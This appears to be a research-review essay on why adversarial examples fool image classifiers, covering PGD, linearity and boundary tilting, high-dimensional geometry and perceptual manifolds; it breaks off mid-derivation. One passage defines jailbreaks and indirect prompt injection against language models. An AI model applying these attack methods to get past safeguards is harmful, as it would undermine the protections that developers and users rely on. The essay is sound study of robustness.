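# Why adversarial attacks on complex machine learning models are hard to interpret, and how to measure the effect of an attack

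## What is an adversarial attack, and what would count as explaining one?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the input of a machine learning model, chosen to make the model give a wrong or unwanted output. The standard examples come from image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of categories. In an example from Mądry and Kolter's tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, a neural network labels a photograph "pig" with 91% confidence. When a faint pattern of noise, multiplied by 0.005, is added to the photograph, the network labels it "airliner" with 99% confidence, though the two pictures look alike to a person. The noise is computed, not random, and Mądry and Kolter compare noise of this kind to a needle in a haystack.

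Adversarial attacks are older than modern neural networks. In its taxonomy of attacks, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces early cases to 1988 and, for spam filters, to 2004. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues and Battista Biggio and colleagues independently found an effective way to compute adversarial inputs for neural networks. NIST calls these evasion attacks, as distinct from poisoning attacks, in which the attacker tampers with the training data.

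Two questions about the pig remain hard. Why did that noise work? And how large was its effect? Both need a little machinery first.

### From a picture to a loss

A picture enters a classifier as a long list of numbers, x, with one number for each colour value of each pixel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. From these the classifier computes one raw score per class, the logit. The class with the highest logit is the model's answer. To turn logits into probabilities, most classifiers use the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

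p(c) = exp z(c) / Σ exp z(j)

where z(c) is the logit of class c and the sum runs over all classes.

Suppose a toy classifier with three classes gives a picture of a pig the logits 4 for pig, 1 for airliner and 0 for dog. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the probability of "pig" is 54.6/58.3, or about 94%. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit, which here is 3. If an attack changes the logits to 2, 3 and 0, the probability of "pig" falls to 26%, the probability of "airliner" rises to 71%, and the margin falls to −1. A negative margin means the model is wrong. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top two classes tie, and it passes somewhere between the original and attacked pictures.

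The usual measure of how badly the model did on one picture is the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p(correct class). It is 0.07 for the original picture above and 1.35 for the attacked one. Training adjusts the model's internal parameters to make this loss small over many examples, and the gradient, a list of slopes, gives the direction of each adjustment. An attacker can instead leave the parameters alone and take the gradient with respect to the input. This gradient has one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that value went up slightly. Mądry and Kolter point out that being able to differentiate through networks makes them both trainable and easy to attack.

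The input gradient has a simple form when written out in logits:

∇L = Σ (p(c) − 1[c is correct]) · ∇z(c)

where the bracket equals 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. For the toy pig this comes to −0.06 times the gradient of the pig logit, plus 0.05 times that of the airliner logit, plus 0.02 times that of the dog logit. So a small step along the gradient pushes against "pig" and towards the other classes, with most weight on whichever is already closest.

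### How large a change may the attacker make?

The difference between the attacked input and the original is the perturbation, written δ. Without a limit on δ, an attack would be trivial, because the attacker could replace the pig with a photograph of an airliner. This limit, called the budget and written ε, usually caps the size of δ in one of three norms. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to the values. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, or the square root of the sum of squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any value.

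The choice of norm can change which of two perturbations counts as larger. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Changing every value by 8/255, a common L∞ limit for images, gives a perturbation of about 0.03 in L∞, 1.7 in L2 and 96 in L1. Changing one value from 0 to 1 gives a perturbation of 1 in all three norms, which is far larger than the first perturbation in L∞ but smaller in L2 and L1.

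These norms are stand-ins for what people care about, which is whether the picture still shows the same thing. Rotating a photograph slightly or shifting it sideways changes many pixel values, but people still recognize what it shows. Mądry and Kolter cite work in which rotation and translation alone fooled leading vision models. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes resistance to norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. The norm-bounded definition was still very useful because it let researchers compare methods with numbers.

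Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce the wrong answer the attacker chose. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to pose either problem. One is to find the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, and the other is to limit the perturbation's size and shift the model's confidence as much as possible within that limit. The first measures a distance and the second a change in output, so they can give different impressions of the same model.

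Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write the fixed-budget problem in its most general form:

worst-case change at x = max d(f(x), f(x′)), over all x′ the budget allows

Here f is the model and d measures the distance between two outputs. For most practical models, nobody can compute the worst case exactly in reasonable time. An attack gives a lower bound, since the worst-case change is at least as large as any change the attack achieves. The formula also doesn't specify d, which could record only whether the label flipped, or measure the fall in probability or the fall in margin.

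Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. With full access, which NIST calls white-box, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients directly. With query access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. NIST divides query attacks into score-based attacks, where the outputs include confidence scores or logits, and decision-based attacks, where they contain only the final label. Recent query methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also avoid most of the querying by building a substitute model, attacking it with full access, and trying the result on the real target. When an attack made on one model also works on another, this is called transfer, and it is one of the stranger facts that an explanation has to cover.

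### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to search for a perturbation with full access is projected gradient descent, or PGD, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the default. For an untargeted attack with an L∞ budget it runs like this:

1. Start from the original picture plus a little random noise, within the budget.
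2. Run the model on the current picture and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move every pixel value by a small fixed step α in that direction.
4. Pull any value that has strayed more than ε from its original back to the edge of the allowed range, and keep all values between 0 and 1. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then start again from other random points and keep the best result.

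Each round replaces x′ with Π(x′ + α · sign ∇L(x′)), where Π is the projection. For example, a pixel has an original value of 0.500, the budget is 8/255 (about 0.031), the step α is 0.008, and the random start moves the pixel to 0.510. If the gradient for that pixel stays positive, the first two steps move it to 0.518 and then 0.526. The third step moves it to 0.534, which is over budget, so the projection returns it to 0.531.

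Taking the sign discards the gradient's size, but this suits an L∞ limit, which lets each value change by up to ε however much the others change. If the loss were linear in the input, the best attack would change every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The Fast Gradient Sign Method, an older attack, does this in a single step. PGD takes smaller steps because a deep network's loss isn't linear, so the gradient changes along the way. A targeted version lowers the loss for the chosen wrong class instead of raising the loss for the right one.

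Mądry and colleagues tested how well PGD searches for damaging perturbations by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better, though isolated points with far higher loss might still exist. They also found that the end points were widely scattered, at angles close to 90 degrees to one another. A single image therefore seems to have many largely unrelated perturbations that do about equal damage, so an explanation of the one PGD happened to return may not apply to the others.

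Experiments usually summarize the results of such searches with two figures. The attack success rate is the share of eligible cases in which the attack achieves its goal, and robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. If a model classifies 90 of 100 pictures correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 60 of those 90, the attack success rate is 67% and the robust accuracy is 30%.

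### When the input is text

Language models fit part of this picture, since they also compute logits, one for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and build a reply one token at a time. The attacks that matter most on them are jailbreaks, inputs that get around a model's safeguards, and prompt injections, which override the developer's instructions. An injection is indirect when the attacker plants the text in something the model will read, such as a web page. These attacks have no norm limiting the size of the change and no single correct label. Rando and colleagues explain that the norm made sense for images because what counts as an error depends on the input, so turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog is not an attack. A harmful reply is unwanted whatever the prompt was, so the attacker has no original to stay near. Yet dropping all limits lets in trivial cases,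 such as asking the model to repeat a harmful passage already in the prompt. Many different replies may be acceptable and many others harmful, so someone or something has to judge them, and Schwinn and colleagues note that human raters may disagree about which are which.

### Three things "explain the attack" can mean

One way to explain the pig is to show which parts of the input mattered. Liu and colleagues call this feature-level interpretation, and its simplest tool is the input gradient, read as a map of which pixels the model's answer depends on. They also observe that with cross-entropy loss, this map with its signs reversed points in the same direction as the loss gradient that an attacker would follow. So for a one-step attack, a gradient map describes the attack correctly but explains little, because it nearly restates how the attacker made the perturbation. Liu and colleagues add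 that raw gradients are noisy and reflect the model's behaviour only for inputs very close to the picture.

Someone else may be asking what changed inside the model. A deep network computes many layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, between the pixels and the logits. Researchers often describe activations in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the model represents internally. To take an invented example, an answer might be that the noise strengthened a feature that normally responds to wings and weakened one that responds to snouts. Finding the real features is a large part of the difficulty. Such an answer would give a mechanism for this picture and this network, but it would not explain how such faint noise could affect those features at all.

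Another question is why such inputs exist across so many models and datasets. It concerns networks and their training in general, with the pig as one example. Proposed explanations include the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, fragile patterns in the training data, and the way networks pack information into limited room. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) reports that no single explanation is generally accepted as covering every case.

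All three kinds of answer are easy to make up after the fact, because among thousands of pixel values and all of a network's activations, something will always correlate with the wrong label. A good explanation should therefore let us predict, much better than chance, which perturbations will work and which will fail. The claim that every network is fragile in every direction fits any successful attack, but it doesn't explain why a perturbation that fools one network doesn't fool another.

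The most demanding test of an explanation is to alter the proposed cause and see whether the attack changes accordingly. If certain pixels caused the error, restoring them should bring back the label "pig", while restoring other pixels should not. If the training data caused the weakness, a model trained on different data should have different weaknesses. This test can still mislead, because researchers can rarely change only one thing about a network. Shrinking one of its layers, for instance, may make it easier to attack for the suspected reason or simply because it is now a worse classifier.

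These tests are demanding, but Stevinson and colleagues have met them on a small scale. They built toy networks in which they could control how much the internal representations of different classes overlapped. From that overlap they predicted the direction of successful attacks and when attacks would fail to transfer. When they gave the network enough dimensions to keep its classes apart, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. They conclude that overlap is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but do not claim it is necessary.

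## Why can an attack on a linear model be explained fully, but not one on a deep network?

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a fixed weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b:

score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Suppose a positive score means "pig" and a negative one "airliner", so that for a picture of a pig the score is the margin. A perturbation δ changes the score by exactly w·δ, whatever the picture shows. An attacker with an L∞ budget of ε who wants the lowest possible score should therefore lower every value that has a positive weight by ε, and raise every value that has a negative weight by ε. In symbols this is δ = −ε · sign(w), or +ε · sign(w) for an attacker who wants a higher score. Either way the score moves by

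ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

which is the budget times the L1 norm of the weights. No other perturbation within the budget does better, because every term in the sum is already as large as the budget allows.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this derivation to show how many tiny changes can add up to a large one. For example, with 3,072 input values, weights of size 0.02 (some positive, some negative) and a budget of 8/255, the attack changes the score by only about 0.0006 per input value, but these changes all have the same sign and add up to 1.93. Random noise that moves each value up or down by 8/255 with equal probability mostly cancels out. Its effect on the score has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.035, so the attack changes the score 55 times as much as typical noise of the same size.

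If the pig starts with a score of 1.5, the attack lowers it to −0.43 and the label flips. (This ignores pixel values too close to 0 or 1 to move the full distance.) Anyone can read off what each value contributed. To bring back "pig", someone would have to undo the change at 682 or more values, and any 682 will do. The attacker could push 340 values the wrong way and still succeed. A vast number of perturbations therefore work, all because w·δ is below −1.5. With that rule, we can predict which perturbations will fool the model and what removing part of one will do.

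An attack can be fully explained and still look meaningless. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits, and 99% under the best attack with a budget of 0.25. The researchers could not recognize any relation between the attack's pattern and 3s and 7s. The arithmetic also takes the weights as given, so it doesn't explain why training produces weights that are so easy to exploit. Much of the later dispute is about that question.

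### What breaks in a deep network

A deep network alternates linear steps with simple non-linear ones. The non-linear step is often a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so a unit with a negative input is "off". As long as no unit switches on or off, the whole network is a linear formula, and the gradient gives its weights. Once a perturbation is large enough to switch a unit, the formula changes.

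Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a toy network that takes a person's age and income (in thousands of dollars) and returns a loan-approval score and a premium:

approval = max(0, −1.7 · age + income + 3)

premium = max(0, 2 · age − 1.3 · income + 3)

A 20-year-old earning $30,000 gets an approval score of 0 and a premium of 4. If age and income rise steadily together until the person is 30 and earns $50,000, the network uses three different formulas along the way, even though it has only two units. For the first third of the way, the approval unit is off and its gradient is zero, so an analyst who looked only at the starting point would conclude that income doesn't affect approval. Both units are on for the middle third. Then the premium unit switches off, and the person ends with an approval score of 2 and a premium of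 0.

Sotoudeh and Thakur's algorithm finds every such piece along a line exactly, often within seconds for networks of more than 60,000 units. We can therefore compute the arithmetic of a particular attack on a deep network, but the result is a long list of local formulas for one line through one picture, and each new picture needs a new list.

Switching also makes it unclear how much each input contributed. Suppose a unit computes max(0, p + q − 1), both inputs start at 0.4, and an attack raises each by 0.2. The output rises from 0 to 0.2. Raising either input alone would have had no effect, so the separate effects add up to zero. But undoing either change removes the entire 0.2, so each input seems responsible for all of it. Splitting the credit evenly is only a convention. In a linear model, the two calculations always agree.

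A deep network also doesn't usually have one perturbation that stands out as the cause, as Mądry and colleagues showed with random restarts. In the linear model, w·δ accounts for every successful attack, but no comparably short rule is known for a deep network.

### Are deep networks too linear?

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial inputs sit in tiny pockets of input space, scattered among normal inputs like the rational numbers among the reals. They blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. A year later Goodfellow and colleagues, Szegedy among them, argued instead that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Designers favour units like the ReLU because nearly linear networks are easier to train, but on this view the same near-linearity makes the networks vulnerable.

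Their main evidence was that the one-step Fast Gradient Sign Method works, even though it treats the network as linear. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, the method made a maxout network (a deep network built from linear pieces) misclassify 89.4% of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. They also plotted the logits along the attack direction and saw nearly straight segments, with wrong answers persisting over long stretches instead of appearing in pockets.

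Linearity also offered an explanation of transfer. If networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, they should share its weaknesses. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked the maxout network and tested two simpler models on the resulting images. When the maxout network and a linear classifier both misclassified a digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for the maxout network and a radial basis function network, which responds only near particular points and is much less linear. The researchers didn't claim that linearity explained all the shared mistakes.

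The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a single gradient step finds adversarial inputs in fully connected networks with random weights. But when Sotoudeh and Thakur used their exact method to test the linearity assumption on several trained networks, they found the networks more non-linear along the fast gradient direction than along a random one. I read this as evidence against strict linearity more than against a rough linear trend, since a function with many small bends can still rise steadily.

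Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) also note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that linearity does not easily explain why PGD, which takes many small steps, beats the one-step method. On a truly linear model, the extra steps would gain nothing. Linearity therefore explains why attacks take little computation to find better than it explains why networks are vulnerable.

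### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the linear argument is based only on the change in score, not on the score itself. A change of 1.93 flips a score of 1.5 but would hardly matter to a score of 20. If extra pixels raise the original score in proportion, the attacker gains nothing from them. To test this, they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. The L2 length of the change needed to fool them on 99% of digits rose from 4.6 to 31, but that is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. Enlarging a picture adds hardly any new information, so the test doesn't settle what happens with more detailed pictures.

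They also showed that linearity alone is not enough to make a model vulnerable, by building a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Every picture had random noise in its left half, and its right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the noise and weigh the right half evenly. To fool it, an attacker has to turn the right half from black towards white, and by then the picture belongs to the other class.

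Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that real pictures fill only a thin sheet of input space (the data manifold) and barely vary in many directions. A decision boundary can tilt a long way in one of these directions and still separate the training pictures, while passing very close to all of them. In one of their examples, the data vary a million times less in one direction than in another, and tilting the boundary from 9 degrees to 81 degrees changes the class of only 0.2% of the data. Yet for a point one unit out along the informative direction, the distance to the boundary falls from 0.99 to 0.16 (the cosines of the two angles), so an attacker needs a perturbation only a sixth as long.

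Tanay and Griffin produced this tilt in linear classifiers by weakening regularisation, the penalty that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. With strong regularisation on the 3s and 7s, the weights pointed within about 4 degrees of the line between the average 3 and the average 7. With weak regularisation, the angle was about 83 degrees, errors on new digits rose, and the perturbations became smaller and looked like noise, much as they do for deep networks. They hypothesised that deep networks suffer from a non-linear version of the same overfitting.

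Later work supports tilting more than overfitting as the cause. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) reports that straight lines between test images cross the boundary at a slant, which is consistent with a tilted boundary but doesn't prove that the tilt causes the vulnerability. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) attributes the poor boundary to slow learning in low-variance directions, so the classifier becomes accurate long before its boundary reaches a safe position. If so, longer training should help, whereas overfitting would normally call for less. Salvatore and colleagues also note that adversarial examples exist on the data manifold, which a boundary tilted in off-manifold directions doesn't explain. Tilting is a proven mechanism in linear models and a plausible partial explanation in deep ones.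 In July 2026, *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) still listed local linearity as one of several explanations.

### Measuring the boundary of a deep network

Both hypotheses make claims about the shape of the decision boundary. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this shape directly in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. They used networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour pictures in ten classes, and 100 test images that the networks classified correctly. For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that produced any wrong label. They then repeated the search, requiring each new perturbation to be at right angles to all the earlier ones, until they had 50.

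On a two-class linear model, an exact version of this search would stop after one step, ignoring the limits on pixel values, because the shortest path to the boundary runs along w and every direction perpendicular to w is parallel to the boundary. With ten classes, the search could find at most nine directions. Paiton and colleagues found all 50 for each of the 100 images.

The distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next, mostly over the first few. The figures below give the accuracy of two networks after a perturbation of a given L2 length along the first and tenth directions. One network had ordinary training, and the other had adversarial training, meaning its training data included attacked images.

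| L2 length | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 84% | 86% | 91% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 10% | 80% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65% | 87% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36% | 74% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 17% |

A perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over 3,072 values, changes each value by about 0.009, or a little over two of the 255 steps of brightness. For the ordinary network, that was enough to reach the boundary in any of the first ten directions. Paiton and colleagues also tried 100 random mixtures of these directions for each image and found that the boundary usually stayed close between them too. This counts strongly against the idea of isolated pockets.

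The search was greedy. Each choice restricted later ones, so the search may have missed places where the boundary was closer, and the distances are therefore upper bounds. Fifty directions are also a small fraction of the 3,072 possible directions. The distances for random mixtures leave out cases where the boundary lay beyond the valid range of pixel values, which made up as much as 60% of the mixtures for the ordinary network. On MNIST, the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of images, so the size of the vulnerable region depends on the data.

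Paiton and colleagues then measured the boundary's curvature, or how sharply it bends, at crossings found for 50 of the images. A flat boundary has zero curvature, and a sphere of radius r has curvature 1/r in every direction. A ReLU network's boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, so for this measurement they trained networks with a smooth substitute for ReLU. They checked their formula on spheres, whose curvature is known. For a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 1, it was correct to many decimal places, while an earlier published formula was off by about 150 on average.

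The boundary bent more near adversarial examples than between pairs of ordinary test images, and more in the directions found by the search than in random ones. Adversarial training flattened the boundary and moved it further away. The training method mattered much more than the architecture.

That result is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the linearity hypothesis, because adversarial training flattens the boundary yet makes the fast gradient attack less effective. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), for instance, uses a larger drop in accuracy under this attack as a sign that a network is more linear. But a network with a flat boundary can resist the attack if the boundary is far from the input, just as a linear model is easy to attack only when its score is small compared with ε‖w‖₁.

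Pictures of decision boundaries often hide this. They are usually made by projecting thousands of dimensions onto two, so inputs that are far apart can land on the same spot. A point that differs from an image by 0.1 along a plotted axis and by 2 along an unplotted one appears to be only 0.1 away. Paiton and colleagues instead drew cross-sections through the image along two chosen directions, which keeps distances within the cross-section correct. But each cross-section shows only one plane, and 50 directions can be paired in 1,225 ways.

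## Do attacks come from the geometry of the input space or from patterns in the data?

Paiton and colleagues found that the decision boundary of an ordinary image classifier passes very close to almost every picture, but their measurements don't explain why. Some researchers attribute this to the geometry of the input space, where thousands of dimensions put almost every point close to almost every large region. Others attribute it to faint patterns in the training data that help to predict the label and that an attacker can fake. Changing the training data would make little difference if geometry were the whole cause, and an untrained network should be hard to attack if faint patterns were the whole cause.

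### Why everything is close together in high dimensions

A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels is a point in a cube with 3,072 dimensions, each running from 0 to 1. Pick any region that fills half of this cube, whatever its shape, and almost every point outside it turns out to be a short distance away. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, describe it with a function α(ε), the largest share of a space that can lie further than ε from a region filling at least half of it. For the cube, with distance measured in L2,

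α(ε) ≤ e^(−πε²)

So at most 4.3% of the cube lies further than 1 from the region, and fewer than four points in a million lie further than 2. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in this formula, but points in the cube get further apart as dimensions are added. Two random points in the 3,072-dimensional cube are typically about 22.6 apart, so 2 is a short distance. Spread evenly, a change of length 2 alters each value in a 32 × 32 picture by 0.036 and each value in a 400 × 400 picture by 0.003, which is less than one of the 255 steps of brightness.

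Suppose a classifier labels less than half of the cube "pig". The other labels fill more than half, so all but a few millionths of the cube either has another label or lies within a distance of 2 from a point that does. This holds for any classifier, regardless of its training. But it describes random points in the cube, nearly all of which look like television static, and it applies to photographs only if they are spread out in a similar way.

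### Adversarial spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, studied a task simple enough for exact proofs. The inputs are points on two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space, with one class at radius 1 and the other at radius 1.3. A small ReLU network trained on 50 million points made no errors when tested on 20 million more.

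They then attacked the model with a version of PGD that could only move along the sphere, so that the correct answer never changed. The attack found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When they trained the model in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

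The explanation is a fact about spheres. Suppose a model misclassifies 1% of the inner sphere. These errors would be furthest from everything else if they all sat together in a cap, the piece that a flat cut slices off. In 500 dimensions, however, nearly all of a sphere's surface is near its equator: the height of a random point above the equator has a standard deviation of 1/√500, or 0.045. A cap with 1% of the surface starts only 2.33 standard deviations up, at a height of 0.10, so a typical point is about that far from an error. In general,

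average distance to the nearest error ≲ Φ⁻¹(p)/√n

where n is the number of dimensions, p is the model's accuracy on the inner sphere, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution falls. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million raises the bound only from 0.10 to 0.21. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks, using three architectures and training sets of different sizes, and the measured distances were close to this bound wherever they could estimate the error rate.

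The theorem assumes data spread evenly over the whole sphere and applies to any model that makes some errors. A model that makes no errors can therefore avoid adversarial examples. With unlimited training data, a network whose units square their inputs learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. With only a million training points, most of the boundary's 500 axes had the wrong length, yet 20 million random tests found no mistakes. In another run, the network started at a perfect solution but had adversarial examples within 1,000 training steps, because training lowered the average loss while the worst-case loss rose. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that needs only a modest amount of training data to make almost no errors on the spheres, attacked or not. In this task, high dimension therefore puts any errors that remain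 after training close to almost every point, but it doesn't create them.

Gilmer and colleagues also checked how far this carries over to MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits but is 6.59 away from a digit on average. A trained convolutional network with a slightly lower error rate, 0.7%, had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry of MNIST would therefore allow a classifier with similar accuracy to have errors about five times farther away, so something else must explain why trained networks are so much easier to attack.

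### Are photographs spread out enough?

A later theorem by Ali Shafahi and colleagues, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues restate, applies even to a classifier that makes no errors on ordinary pictures. If the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to a class, then the share of that class's pictures that are misclassified or within ε of another label is at least

1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

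Here U is the highest density the class reaches anywhere in the cube, and the guarantee is weaker for classes that are packed more tightly. If pictures of pigs were spread evenly over the cube, U would be 1, and at ε = 2 practically all of them would be vulnerable. If they were spread evenly over a millionth of the cube, U would be a million, and the guarantee would cover only 72% of them.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how tightly real classes are packed by fitting a box around each class's pictures, aligned with the directions in which the pictures vary most, and computing its volume. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 × 32 pixels, the average box had a volume of about e^(−0.80 × 3,072), or e^(−2,458). With U at least e^2,458, the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 28. That is further than the typical distance between two random points in the cube, and an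 attacker allowed to make a change that large could replace the picture with another one. At 96 × 96 pixels, the classes were packed even more tightly. The volumes are rough because the researchers had only 300 seed photographs per class and had to flip, crop and filter them to get 30,000, but the resulting error would have to be enormous for the theorem to give a useful guarantee.

None of this shows that photographs are safe. A robust classifier can exist only if there is tight packing and the classes are far enough apart. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe checking this separation for real pictures as generally intractable, so they turned to experiments.

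### What happens when pictures get larger

The experiment used three image collections (vegetable seeds, food, and pictures made by ten image generators), with every picture shrunk to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. This changes the number of dimensions while keeping the subject the same. The experiment tested 192 networks, each trained at a single resolution, covering four architectures with and without defences. The measure for each network was the smallest mean squared change per value that fooled it on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly.

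Attacks on larger pictures needed smaller changes per value. As resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels, the mean squared change for the most robust network at each resolution fell by a factor of about 6 on pictures of food and more than 20 on generated pictures.

Whether the attacks got smaller overall depends on the measure. On the food pictures, fooling an adversarially trained ResNet-50 (a widely used image network) took a mean squared change of 0.000316 at 64 pixels and 0.0000568 at 400 pixels. But the L2 length of the perturbation rose from 2.0 to 5.2, because the larger picture has 39 times as many values. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on the generated pictures, both measures fell, with the L2 length going from 0.29 to 0.16. If an attack needed the same L2 length at every size, as the formula for the cube suggests for evenly spread data, the mean squared change would fall by a factor of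 39. It fell by less than that for the adversarially trained network and by more for the ordinary one.

The cause is also uncertain, because larger pictures contain more detail as well as more dimensions. One group of networks in the study was built on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and resizes every picture to 224 × 224 before processing it. On seeds, the mean squared change needed to fool the undefended version still fell tenfold as the pictures grew from 64 to 400 pixels. The network's own input had the same number of dimensions throughout, while the number of values the attacker could set and the detail in the photographs both grew. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry and data together or from the architecture of the networks.

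They also proved a theorem about targeted attacks. If every label covers at least a fixed share V of the cube, then choosing the label adds at most about √(ln(1/V)/π) to the L2 length in the guarantee. For a label that covers a tenth of the cube, this is 0.86 in any number of dimensions. The proof again assumes that no class is too tightly packed, which their measurements contradict. In the experiments, the extra mean squared change for a targeted attack still shrank as the pictures grew, as predicted, even though the proof doesn't cover this case.

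### Networks that have never seen data

Another kind of theorem makes no assumptions about how images are distributed. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) studies an untrained convolutional network, the standard type for images, which has random weights and sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of its output. The paper proves that for any fixed input with values of limited size, a single gradient step of bounded length flips the sign with probability at least 0.95. For typical inputs, this step is about 1/√N of the input's length, where N is the number of input values, and that is essentially as small as it could be.

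The proof combines three facts, each of which holds with high probability: the output is not large, the gradient at the input is not tiny, and the gradient barely changes nearby. For example, suppose the output is between -1 and 1, the gradient at the input has length at least 3, and the gradient changes so little within a distance of 2/3 that its length stays above 2. If the output is positive, moving the input 2/3 of a unit against the gradient lowers the output by at least 4/3, making it negative. The proof establishes the local linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues assumed, and it extends the earlier proof for fully connected networks to convolutional ones.

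The theorem covers networks with a fixed number of layers, widths that do not grow much from layer to layer, and smooth activation functions, which excludes the ReLU. An untrained network has not learned to give correct answers, so "adversarial" here means only that the output changes sign. Training may remove this weakness or add others. Still, the result shows that a network can be easy to attack without having learned any pattern from data, which is evidence against the claim that such patterns are the only cause.

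### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues moved the argument from the space of pictures to the region that a trained network assigns to each class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all inputs that it places in the class with high confidence:

{x in the cube : p(c | x) > 0.9}

The set of images that a network confidently labels "cat" includes photographs of cats, but also any static that gets the same confident label. One hypothesis is that this set extends in so many directions that every picture, whatever it shows, is close to it.

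To sample the set, they started from random noise, with pixel values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and followed the gradient that raises the probability of "cat". After each step they pulled the values back between 0 and 1, and they stopped once the probability passed 0.9. They collected up to a million samples per class and estimated the dimension in two ways.

The participation ratio uses the variance of the samples along each of their principal directions, λ₁, λ₂ and so on:

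d = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If samples vary equally in three directions, d is 3. If the variances are 1, 0.1 and 0.1, d is about 1.4. The other estimate compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. These distances are almost equal when the dimension is high, so a ratio near 1 indicates a high dimension. This method needs a very large number of samples and gives only a lower bound when the dimension is high.

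For a standard network on CIFAR-10, with 94.8% ordinary accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and the neighbour method gave at least 500. For photographs from a single class, the participation ratio was about 10 and the neighbour method gave about 20. CLIP showed a similar gap. Its samples for gibberish had about the same dimension as its samples for "a photo of a bedroom", and both looked like noise.

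To link dimension to attacks, Salvatore and colleagues worked out a toy case. They replaced the perceptual manifold with a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a D-dimensional space, and derived the expected squared distance from a random point to it:

distance² ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

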